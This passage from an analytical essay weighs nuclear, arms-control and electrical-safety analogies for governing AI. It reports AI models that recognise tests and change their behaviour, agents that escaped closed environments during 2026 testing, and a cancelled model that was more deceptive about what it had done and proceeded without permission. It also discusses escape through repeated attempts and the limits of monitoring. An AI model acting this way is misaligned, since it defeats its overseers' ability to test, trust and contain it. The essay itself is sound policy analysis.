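An agent can also keep trying. Even if each attempt has only a one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance that at least one of a million independent attempts succeeds is about 63% (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000). Real attempts would not be independent, so the true figure would be lower if the agent only repeats what has already failed and higher if it learns from each failure. Many copies of one model can run at once, so a large number of attempts need not take long.

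Testing is also less informative for AI than for nuclear plants, because a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour, whereas a pump works the same whether or not an inspector is watching. 卜 notes that OpenAI's guidelines tell developers to check for this.

Nuclear plants do face saboteurs and thieves. At Chernobyl, even the operators switched off some protection systems to complete a test. An advocate could therefore argue that the industry has long experience with people who try to get past its safeguards, but most of that experience lies outside the safety record described above. As Siu and colleagues point out, the usual estimates of core-damage frequency leave out security-related scenarios. Plants deal with intruders by other means, including guards, background checks and drills with mock attackers.

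Plant security is thus a better analogy for this part of the argument than reactor safety. Its drills closely resemble OpenAI's tests, in which teams of the company's strongest models try to reach the internet or escape from their environments. The match is imperfect because a containment test with today's strongest model shows little about a later model that is better at finding flaws. Mock attackers at a power station, by contrast, have roughly the same abilities as real ones because both are human.

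Goal-directed behaviour is a critical difference for the claim that engineering and licensing can keep the most capable AI systems under control, unless developers find a substitute for the predictable failure and independent barriers that nuclear safety relies on. It is a counteracting cause for the claim that engineering and licensing can reduce the harm AI does, because many AI systems only classify images or answer single questions, and barriers that a very capable agent could defeat may still stop weaker ones.

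### Can oversight and engineering adapt?

As Hatz explains, advocates of what nuclear regulators call affirmative safety want developers to demonstrate that certain risks stay below thresholds set in advance, so that a regulator doesn't have to prove a system dangerous before acting. These advocates can reply that an agent that looks for gaps is another hazard for the safety case to address, and that a developer who can't show the barriers will hold against it doesn't get permission to proceed.

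Some of this already happens voluntarily. In August 2026 OpenAI described a two-week pause in part of its training while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It later cancelled the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests. According to thezvi, the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and more willing to proceed without permission. In this case testing found a fault, and someone with the authority to stop the release did so. But the newer model had also become worse in the respects that make containment difficult, which is a reason not to be complacent.

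Makrehchi suggests a test of whether such efforts are enough. AI remains governable by familiar means if audits, adversarial testing and incident reporting reliably reduce harm, but not if harm grows faster than oversight. A few months of pauses and new guidelines are too short a record to apply this test with any confidence. thezvi thinks that fully using OpenAI's guidelines would greatly improve on current practice, but is not sure that it would be enough.

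Liability could provide a check that does not depend on anyone's risk model. Hatz describes proposals to adapt nuclear liability law, which makes the operator responsible for an accident, usually up to a limit and with compulsory insurance. Raju sees the nuclear industry's position on liability as a sign that it does not trust its own lowest risk estimates. A company that believed the risk was one in ten million would have little reason to fear paying for an accident. Regulators could ask AI developers what risks they are willing to insure, although no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe.

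The main difficulty with affirmative safety is getting the evidence. An applicant for a reactor licence can cite equations, component records and feedback that anyone can measure. An AI developer has mostly test results, which may be misleading if the model recognises that it is being tested. Research on models' internal workings may eventually provide better evidence. Monitoring what models write as they reason helps for now, but InfoCom reports OpenAI's finding that this monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

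If a government copied the nuclear rule strictly and refused permission whenever the evidence fell short, it might protect the public very well by preventing companies from building the most capable AI systems. That is a strong argument for licensing, but not evidence that engineering and licensing together can make those systems safe to build, as they did with reactors.

The analogy passes Bartha's test for the modest conclusion. Layered protection, independent review and learning from accidents all helped to make reactors safer. AI has the beginnings of each, and no known difference between AI and reactors prevents these measures from reducing harm. The analogy currently fails the test for the conclusion about control. An advocate could change that by showing that developers can predict how capable agents will fail, or by building barriers that hold however the agent behaves.

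### Chernobyl as a warning

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use nuclear reactors as a warning about AI. They argue that if anyone builds an AI far more capable than humans with anything like current methods, it will kill everyone. They cite Chernobyl as an example of an engineering problem that is hard for reasons that also apply to AI. The reaction can accelerate faster than human operators can respond, it amplifies itself, and only a narrow margin separates a working reactor from an exploding one. They add that the engineers at Chernobyl understood reactors much better than anyone understands modern AI.

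Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a catastrophe will happen, so their analogy needs a strong prior association between the features they cite and disaster. The association is weak because all reactors have the narrow margin and the self-feeding reaction, and nearly all of them have run without exploding. Chernobyl was different because steam sped up its reaction, its control rods were badly designed, and its operators had switched off protections. The features that Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise therefore make a disaster possible without making it likely, at least where engineers understand the physics.

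Poor understanding has a clear counterpart in AI. Rapid self-feeding growth may have one too if AI systems come to do most of the work of improving AI, but nobody yet knows how fast that growth would be or how narrow the margin would be. These parallels are enough to make it plausible on its face that even skilled, well-intentioned developers could lose control of an advanced system.

The history of reactors doesn't support the further claim that everyone would die. Even at Chernobyl the damage was limited, because a burning reactor does not act to stop people from putting out the fire. An AI system might, which is the same difference that undermined the reassuring argument. This difference makes AI more dangerous, but it also means that no reactor accident can show how such a system would behave. Yudkowsky and Soares instead argue directly from how developers train AI and what goals the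 training produces, and the strength of those arguments does not depend on the history of reactors.

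## Does the control of nuclear weapons carry over to AI?

According to the nuclear weapons argument, states have avoided nuclear catastrophe through deterrence and agreed limits, so they can avoid catastrophe with AI in the same way. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. But nobody can explain the absence of nuclear war as precisely or confidently as engineers can explain why most reactors don't melt down. The procedure adapted from Bartha requires such an explanation before anyone considers AI.

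### Why has there been no nuclear war since 1945?

The best-known explanation is deterrence. By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the other, so neither could gain by striking first. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought deterrence so dependable that he expected the slow spread of nuclear weapons to make war less likely.

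Deterrence does not easily explain why the United States never used nuclear weapons against North Vietnam, which had none. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes such restraint largely to a taboo, in which leaders came to see nuclear weapons as something a decent country does not use. It is unclear how strong the taboo is. In a survey that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, most Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians and save 20,000 American soldiers.

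Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, credit dialogue between the superpowers with preventing nuclear war. Letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev helped end the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. But the hotline between Washington and Moscow opened only in 1963, and the first treaties limiting the two arsenals came in 1972, so neither can explain why there was no nuclear war in the 1950s. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary during the crisis, later said that luck had prevented a nuclear war.

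These explanations are compatible, and few people rely on only one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using deterrence to control AI, yet it credits deterrence only "in part" for preventing nuclear war.

Eighty-one years without a nuclear war are too few to establish how likely one is. If the chance of nuclear war were one in 1,000 every year, the probability of 81 years without one would be 0.999⁸¹, or about 0.92. If the annual chance were one in 100, the probability would be 0.99⁸¹, or about 0.44. The record is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one. Over a century, though, the lower risk implies about a 10% chance of nuclear war and the higher risk about a 63% chance.

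### Two near misses

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to surface. The Americans did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear weapon. It had lost contact with Moscow, and according to one crew member, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, helped calm him. Accounts differ on how close the captain came to firing.

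On 26 September 1983 Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He distrusted the new warning system, and he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. Nobody knows what would have happened if he had reported an attack, since his superiors might have waited for confirmation from radar.

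Deterrence may have discouraged deliberate attacks while making an accidental war more likely. Its defenders can claim both cases as successes. The officers knew what a nuclear war would mean, which gave them a reason to be careful, and Petrov relied on the logic of deterrence when he reasoned that an attack with five missiles would only have invited retaliation. But the destroyers' crews didn't know about the torpedo, so it couldn't deter them. In 1983 deterrence had also helped to create the danger. To make retaliation certain, each side wanted to be able to launch its missiles before incoming ones destroyed them, which left only minutes to judge a warning.

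The nuclear near misses also support the warning that rivalry over a dangerous technology such as AI can lead to a disaster nobody wants. They do not show that it will, because the rivalry over nuclear weapons did not end in nuclear war.

The reassuring argument combines claims that need to be tested separately. One is that threats can deter states from developing AI dangerously, and another is that inspectors can verify limits on AI. Some people also hope that an international body could take charge of the most dangerous work, as the United States proposed for nuclear energy in 1946.

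### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a counterpart to mutual assured destruction, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If a state tries to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Since every state expects this, none makes the attempt. Once spies had learned about a project, insiders or hackers would first quietly corrupt the training data or the model's weights. Open cyberattacks on cooling and power supplies could then follow, and finally missile strikes on the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the leading AI powers are already in this position, because large data centres are so hard to protect. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it above ground and cost several hundred billion dollars in total.

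In 1972 the superpowers agreed to limit their defences against missiles, since a country that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Drawing on that agreement, Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar one not to fortify data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also draw on the Cold War but recommend making the AI industry more resilient. Each side can cite history, because deterrence required cities to be vulnerable and missiles to be well protected, in silos and submarines. The dispute is partly about whether a data centre is more like a city or a missile. It resembles a city because it serves millions of civilians, and a missile because it may also be a source of military power.

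Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas this proposal threatens action beforehand, so its closest precedents are attempts to stop countries from getting the bomb. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mentions Allied sabotage of the German nuclear programme during the Second World War, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. These precedents are not very encouraging. Martin and Halina point out in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that Germany was nowhere near a working bomb. North Korea now has an arsenal. None of the three countries could have retaliated on the scale that the United States or China could. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

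A nuclear explosion is also unmistakable, while a dangerous AI project may look like an ordinary one, with the same chips, buildings and staff. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than Hendrycks and colleagues admit. Suppose, for illustration, spies examine 100 large AI projects, five of which are attempts at dominance. If they recognise 80% of those attempts but also wrongly flag 10% of the ordinary projects, they will flag four real attempts and nine or ten ordinary projects.

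| | Flagged as dangerous | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at dominance (5) | 4 | 1 |
| Ordinary projects (95) | 9.5 | 85.5 |

About 70% of the warnings would be false, and one real attempt in five would go unnoticed. A government that acted on every warning would mostly attack ordinary projects, but waiting for certainty might mean acting too late. Under a sabotage regime, governments would repeatedly face the problem Petrov faced once. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so they need not rely on spies alone, but deterrence would then depend on those inspections working.

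Even fairly unreliable sabotage could deter a state from racing to build human-level AI. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe but reject the reasoning of people who want their country to race. Each side gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mean only the order of the numbers to matter, but if the numbers were exact and sabotage would leave a lone racer with nothing, we could calculate how reliable sabotage must be. If it succeeds with probability *q*, racing against a rival who holds back is worth 4(1 − *q*) points, which is less than the 3 points for restraint when *q* is above 1/4.

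A threat to sabotage AI projects would deter a state only if its leaders believed the threat. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, writes that among other things, the scheme requires China to prefer the risk of war to American domination, and the United States to prefer conceding some AI development to a war with China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that leaders who believed advanced AI brings dominance would also have a reason to start a preventive war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, therefore suggests mutual restraint and resilience instead of such threats.

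AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends the proposal by arguing that intelligence agencies already have a mandate to spy on rivals and prepare attacks on their technology, and that Chinese analysts probably understand the situation as well as American ones do. This makes it more credible that states could commit sabotage, but doesn't establish when they should.

AI's many civilian uses hide the act that the threat is supposed to deter, which is a critical difference from nuclear weapons. Another is that there is no agreed view of the danger. After Hiroshima, leaders on both sides knew roughly what a nuclear war would do. Even before the first atomic test, scientists could calculate the chance that it would ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and the calculations put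 the risk below that. No comparable calculation exists for AI, so two governments could look at the same project and disagree about whether stopping it is worth risking a war.

Private ownership matters less, because a company's data centre is no harder to sabotage than a government's. But deterrence works by influencing decisions, and some AI disasters might not involve a decision to cause harm. No government chose to let OpenAI's agents leave their closed environments in 2026. The threat of sabotage could discourage a state from permitting risky projects, but it can't deter an accident in a project that everyone thought was safe.

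### Could inspectors verify limits on AI?

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not making them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, these countries declare their nuclear material. Inspectors compare the declarations with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough that someone might be able to build a bomb, and it plans inspections to detect the loss of that much in time for other countries to respond.

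The International Atomic Energy Agency has a mixed record. Its inspectors visited declared sites in Iraq during the 1980s but missed a secret weapons programme that was discovered after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then gained wider inspection powers in countries that agreed to them. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and soon afterwards announced that it was withdrawing from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

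The International Atomic Energy Agency does not limit the arsenals of the United States, Russia or China. The United States and the Soviet Union limited theirs through separate treaties, which they verified at first mainly by satellite and from 1988 also by inspecting each other's bases. The United States and China lead in AI, so an agreement between them would resemble these treaties more than the agency's work.

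Mauricio Baker studied several kinds of nuclear agreement in his 2023 report *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. He concluded that verifying limits on AI need be no harder than what nuclear inspectors have managed, provided that advanced AI still requires thousands of specialised chips and that governments prepare. They would need an affordable way to check what the chips have been doing without exposing secrets, and a partial inspection system that they could extend quickly once they had the political will.

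Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a similar conflict between openness and secrecy. Under arms treaties from the 1990s onward, they counted warheads through covers that hid the design. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine the code at a data centre and report only whether the site had complied. They call the idea speculative, and both sides would have to trust the AI system.

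Ian Stewart argued in 2023 that the International Atomic Energy Agency may be a poor model for AI. Hatz reports his reasons: AI is digital and hard to detect, and much of the research takes place outside governments. Baker and Stewart disagree less than it seems, because Baker's case depends on the chips. While a company is training an advanced model, inspectors can look for a large data centre. After training, the model is a file that people can copy, so Stewart's objection is much stronger. Inspection could therefore work for limits on training, but not for limits on who has a model that has already been leaked or published.

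Whether governments can make AI companies comply with controls matters more than whether AI is developed privately. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models from companies in 2023 and two from governments. Private companies also own Japan's nuclear power stations, and the International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect them because the Japanese government agreed to inspections and can make the companies comply. Governments could acquire the same power over AI companies by passing laws, and the Outer Space Treaty already makes states responsible for what their companies do in space.

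The analogy is weaker for civilian uses. Klyman and Piliero explain that nuclear power does not require enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from used fuel, so inspectors can treat these activities as warning signs. AI has no such dividing line, since a model that helps chemists design medicines might also help someone make a nerve agent. This difference is critical if inspectors must separate peaceful AI from dangerous AI, but not if they only have to measure the size of training runs. However, a limit on size would also restrict peaceful work.

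Klyman and Piliero prefer to regulate conduct, following the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. That agreement restricted how American and Soviet ships behaved near each other and required warning of dangerous manoeuvres, but did not limit the ships themselves. A similar agreement could oblige states to report dangerous AI incidents or give notice of large training runs. It would not need to define a dangerous model, though a state that failed to report might still go undetected.

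### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a committee under two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, proposed an international authority to control uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. The committee doubted that inspectors could keep watch on rival national programmes. But if the authority alone were allowed to do such work, any country caught doing it would be breaking the rules, whatever purpose it claimed.

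Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June. He added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators, and that the United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was working. The Soviet Union replied that the United States should give up its bombs first. Each side was asking the other to take the risk of acting first. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

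According to Hatz, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe concluded in 2021 that the plan failed because of the growing hostility of the Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. They think secrecy may also do harm in AI policy, because it can damage a government's own deliberations and the trust that cooperation requires. But they are somewhat encouraged by how far the plan got. Between 1944 and 1951, influential people seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive, and they might do so again if AI caused a similar sense of crisis.

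Another study that Hatz reviews, by Boudreaux and colleagues, compares the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The treaty became possible once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean and why restraint would benefit them.

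This failed negotiation supports a pessimistic argument about AI, that the leading country will offer terms that preserve its lead and its rival will refuse them. The argument is plausible, but one failure can't show that every similar negotiation will fail. Rivals may also be able to agree once they are more equal. However, the superpowers took 23 years after the first Soviet test to agree on limits to their arsenals, and there may not be that much time with AI.

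Even if governments resolved their political disagreements, an authority for AI would have a harder job than the one Acheson and Lilienthal imagined. In 1946 the American government owned the facilities it was offering to hand over, while today it would have to take data centres and models from companies. Dangerous nuclear work was also easier to separate from the rest of the economy, whereas an authority with a monopoly on advanced AI would control tools that banks, hospitals and factories use every day. Both differences are critical for a full copy of the plan, though perhaps not for an authority that ran only the few largest training projects.

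Private ownership may make voluntary restraint easier. In 1945 a group of physicists in Chicago urged the American government not to use the atomic bomb in war, and predicted an arms race. Martin and Halina emphasise that the scientists had no control over the weapon they had helped to create. An AI company can withhold a model without first persuading a government, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but it can't make its competitors do the same.

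### What have the United States and China agreed?

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the talks would take place by November. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry said the two countries would also set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

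The planned US-China channel for AI incidents resembles the hotline of 1963 more than the International Atomic Energy Agency, since it would carry warnings but not verify anything. It could help if an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other and the victim had to decide whether this was an attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they notify each other. The private ownership of AI causes a practical problem here, because a government can't warn the other about incidents that companies haven't reported to it.

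A hotline would not have helped much in either near miss, because B-59 was out of contact and Petrov had only minutes. In both cases the outcome may have depended on someone able to question a mistaken belief. This gives some support to a further understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

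Keeping a person in the process may not be enough. Petrov helped because he doubted his machine. But in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warns that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The understanding between the US and Chinese leaders also did not appear in any written statement after their meeting.

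Neither the United States nor China has accepted limits on how capable its AI may become. Trump has said that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and that the technology is almost completely good. Bessent says that American companies must keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. AsiaOne reports that the US tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US security official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. So the two governments have begun to talk about accidents, which neither wants, but have not found the shared interest in restraint that Boudreaux considers necessary.

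TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have yet to explain which operations count as major, how much a human must do, or how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring could be especially hard because a satellite can photograph a missile silo, but it can't show whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's.

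## Does the way electricity was made safe carry over to AI?

According to the electricity argument, people will create standards for AI, and those standards will be good enough. Zaremba claims only that they can be good enough. Supporting either claim requires explaining how electricity became safe.

### From the first fires to the first code

Edison presented his light bulb in 1879, amid claims that electric lighting posed no danger of fire. By 1881 one insurer had counted 23 fires in 65 New England textile mills. Installers had no rules, so they improvised. Fire insurers paid for much of the damage and were among the first to act. According to Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC History and Purpose*, the insurers' national board adopted wiring rules in 1882, the year the Pearl Street station opened.

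Electricity also killed people directly. In October 1889 the lineman John Feeks touched a live wire above a Manhattan street, and his body hung among the wires in front of a lunchtime crowd. No reliable national figures exist for such deaths in the 1880s.

In 1892 insurers considered refusing to cover the World's Fair in Chicago because its builders were running miles of wiring close to flammable jute and plaster walls. They brought in William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer from Boston, to inspect it. Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), the company's own history, says the insurers issued the policies at least partly because of his inspections. In 1894, with money from insurers and some manufacturers, Merrill founded the testing bureau that became Underwriters Laboratories. Its first official report concerned an asbestos paper whose maker called it fireproof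 and nonabsorbent. Merrill found that the paper was fireproof but absorbed moisture and did not insulate.

By 1895 the United States had five conflicting wiring codes. Engineers, insurers, street railways and telegraph companies met in New York the following March to agree on one, as shown by the attendance list in Mike Holt Enterprises' *National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules, March 1896*. Electrical Contractor's *125 and Counting* reports that they sent a draft to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe for comment. The first National Electrical Code appeared in 1897. In 1906 Merrill's laboratory began to label products that met its standards. Its inspectors also visited the factories, since a manufacturer could submit a good sample and then sell something worse. About half of the products submitted passed, and manufacturers paid the fee either way.

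Much of the protection inside a building came from a simple device, the fuse. It is a strip of metal that melts when too much current flows through it, which breaks the circuit before the wires in the wall get hot enough to start a fire. The heat produced in a wire rises with the square of the current, so doubling the current produces four times the heat. A circuit breaker does the same job with a switch that someone can reset.

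### What the protection depended on

Four conditions seem to have mattered most.

Electrical accidents were local and visible. When bad wiring burned down a mill, other mills kept running, and anyone could inspect the ruins. Merrill's laboratory published a regular list of fires and deaths, with headlines such as "Lineman Killed by Touching Nearby Wires," so that engineers elsewhere could learn from them.

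Engineers could reproduce the causes of electrical fires. At a reception for insurers, Merrill's staff showed how quickly a light bulb set fire to a paper lampshade and how current burned holes in metal pipes. A bulb and a lampshade behave the same way in Chicago as in Boston, so one laboratory could find faults for the whole country.

A cheap device, the fuse, could interrupt an electrical accident. It works whatever caused the overload, and nothing in the circuit adapts to get around it.

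Finally, insurers bore much of the cost. They saved money when buildings did not burn, and they could refuse to cover a building with dangerous wiring. Without them, someone else would have had to pay for the laboratory and give manufacturers a reason to submit their products.

These conditions also explain what the system missed. Underwriters Laboratories acknowledges that its work and that of other fire experts helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. Asbestos saved many people from fire, but its fibres killed people who inhaled them. The diseases take decades to develop, so a fire test could not reveal them, and fire insurers did not pay for them. Electric shock was a visible danger, but a fuse offers little protection against it, because a household fuse may allow 15 amperes and about a tenth of an ampere through the chest can kill. Devices that detect current leaking through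 a person and cut the power in a fraction of a second entered the Code only around 1970, more than seventy years after its first edition.

### The blackout of 2003

Wiring rules protect one building at a time. A power grid connects thousands of generators and millions of customers, and its failures can spread.

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, and its operators did not notice. Over the next hour and a half, three of its high-voltage lines sagged into trees that the company had allowed to grow too tall. Protective relays, the grid's version of circuit breakers, disconnected each line. The current moved to other lines and overloaded them. Shortly after four o'clock, a relay disconnected another major line that had no fault, because it could not distinguish a very heavy load from a short circuit. Within minutes the failure had spread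 through parts of eight states and Ontario, more than 260 power plants had shut down, and about 50 million people had lost power. The researchers Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later attributed about 90 deaths in New York City to the blackout.

A small example shows how the relays helped the failure to spread. Suppose four lines each carry 80 units of power and can safely carry 100. If a relay disconnects one of them, the other three must carry 320/3, or about 107 units each. Their relays then disconnect them too, although they have no fault. If each line had been carrying 70 units, the other three would have carried about 93 each, and the failure would have stopped there. Whether local protection contains a failure or spreads it therefore depends on how much spare capacity the rest of the system has.

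The relays prevented a lot of damage to equipment, which is one reason most customers had power again within two days. But preventing another blackout required utilities to coordinate. Reliability rules for the grid had been voluntary, and in 2005 Congress passed a law to make them enforceable.

Electricity presented two safety problems. Engineers could deal with faulty wiring through testing and cheap devices in each building, but dealing with grid failures required someone to oversee the whole network. People who find the history of electricity reassuring are usually thinking of the wiring.

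### AI as a "normal technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean that AI is unimportant. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that it does not mean mundane or predictable either.

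Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim about safety is that risks arise mostly when people use AI, so most defences belong at that stage too. For example, a criminal might use a model to write an email that tricks an employee into revealing a password. Whether a persuasive email is marketing or fraud depends on how it is used, which the model cannot detect. Training the model to refuse such requests would either block honest users or fail to stop the criminal. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work against fraudulent emails whether a person or a model wrote them. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor think the best time to stop someone making a biological weapon is when they try to buy the materials.

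For accidents, they recommend methods from older branches of engineering. A system can be given access only to what its task requires, and an automatic stop can halt it when it passes a set limit. After the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading apparently played a part, stock exchanges adopted new limits of this kind, called circuit breakers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that a very capable AI must become uncontrollable. In their account of this fear, growing capability gives AI systems power, and power leads to loss of control. People who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop a capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead limit its power. They argue that organisations will not trust a system with important decisions until it has done well at less important ones. If a robot stole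 paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly, the owner would soon stop using it.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument that AI's economic effects will be slow, because they expect it to spread through the economy at a pace similar to electricity's. Factories gained little productivity from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central station, largely because owners had to redesign them around production lines.

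Even if they are right about this, harm could still come quickly. The mill fires of 1881 happened decades before factories gained much from electrification. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a follow-up from May 2026, makes the same distinction, noting that an attacker can do harm without waiting for a company to reorganise. It responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts the economic argument but not the one about safety. He thinks AI is abnormal because it can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers didn't expect, and that this may justify stopping companies from releasing some products.

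Other critics expect AI itself to become a different kind of thing. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop, and that the resulting systems will be able to do what Narayanan and Kapoor assume they can't. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also thinks people cannot treat AI as a normal technology if it advances as far as he expects. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035. But the version on the forum LessWrong objects that gradual effects do not make a technology normal, and that the effects may be gradual only at first.

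That objection is sound, because two technologies can spread at the same speed and differ in everything that matters for safety. But the critics' main argument is also a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that developers already use AI to build AI, and the two expect this use to increase gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement takes off. The history of electricity cannot settle the dispute, because electricity played no part in its own design. Makrehchi proposes watching for systems that materially improve their own training or deployment without human oversight, which he would count as evidence of a break with the past.

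### Is the danger in the use or in the system?

The two camps disagree mainly about whether the danger comes from particular uses of AI or from the system itself. AI may meet the conditions that made wiring safe if the danger comes from particular uses, but most of those conditions are in doubt if it comes from the system.

| What electrical safety depended on | If the danger is in the use | If the danger is in the system |
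|---|---|---|
| Accidents were local and visible | Often true, but not when harm is slow or spread out | Doubtful, because many copies can fail together or hide a fault |
| Engineers could reproduce the cause | Partly true | Doubtful if the model recognises a test |
| A cheap device could interrupt the accident | Often true | True only if the system cannot get around the device |
| Insurers bore the cost | Possible when losses are separate | Unlikely when many losses come at once |

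Some harm from AI is easy to trace. When a self-driving car hits someone, investigators know which car it was and who made it. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms have done. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. For those that resemble social media, the comparison with wiring is weak, and asbestos may be the better precedent.

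People can sometimes find the cause of an AI failure too, as they did with a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One reason was that it had learned to treat a doctor's antibiotic prescription as a sign of sepsis, which doesn't help warn a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the illness. Once someone has found a flaw like this, others can look for it elsewhere, as they can with an electrical fault. However, a test of a lamp is a better guide to how it will behave in a stranger's house than a test of a general-purpose model is to how it will behave in a stranger's business, because the model's behaviour depends on the instructions and tools that each user gives it.

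Interruption works well for many uses of AI. A bank can limit how much money an AI system may transfer, just as a fuse limits current, without knowing why the system made a mistake. The limit is less dependable against a system that pursues a goal and works around safeguards that block it, which was also the main problem with the comparison to reactors.

The agents that left OpenAI's closed environments in 2026 did so during testing and training, before any customer had used them. This counts against the claim that risks arise mostly in deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that giving an agent tools and a network connection is already a form of deployment, and that tighter access and better-defended targets would have reduced the harm. This answer has some force, because restricting access and defending targets are ordinary security measures. But it also means that developers need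 safeguards inside the laboratory, where customers and sector regulators have no control.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception by AI systems as an engineering problem, which developers can address by examining a model's internal workings and using other AI to detect it. They may be right, but these are defences in the system, and a hospital that buys a model cannot easily check whether it behaved well only because it recognised a test. The argument that organisations will trust AI with more only after it has proved reliable also depends on developers solving this problem, since a deceptive system could do well at every unimportant task. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe alignment, the effort to make a system act as its developers and users intend, as one of a broad range of defences. They want resilience, society's ability to withstand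 and recover from harm, to become central, and they call for more evidence on whether AI will improve itself.

### Many users of a few models

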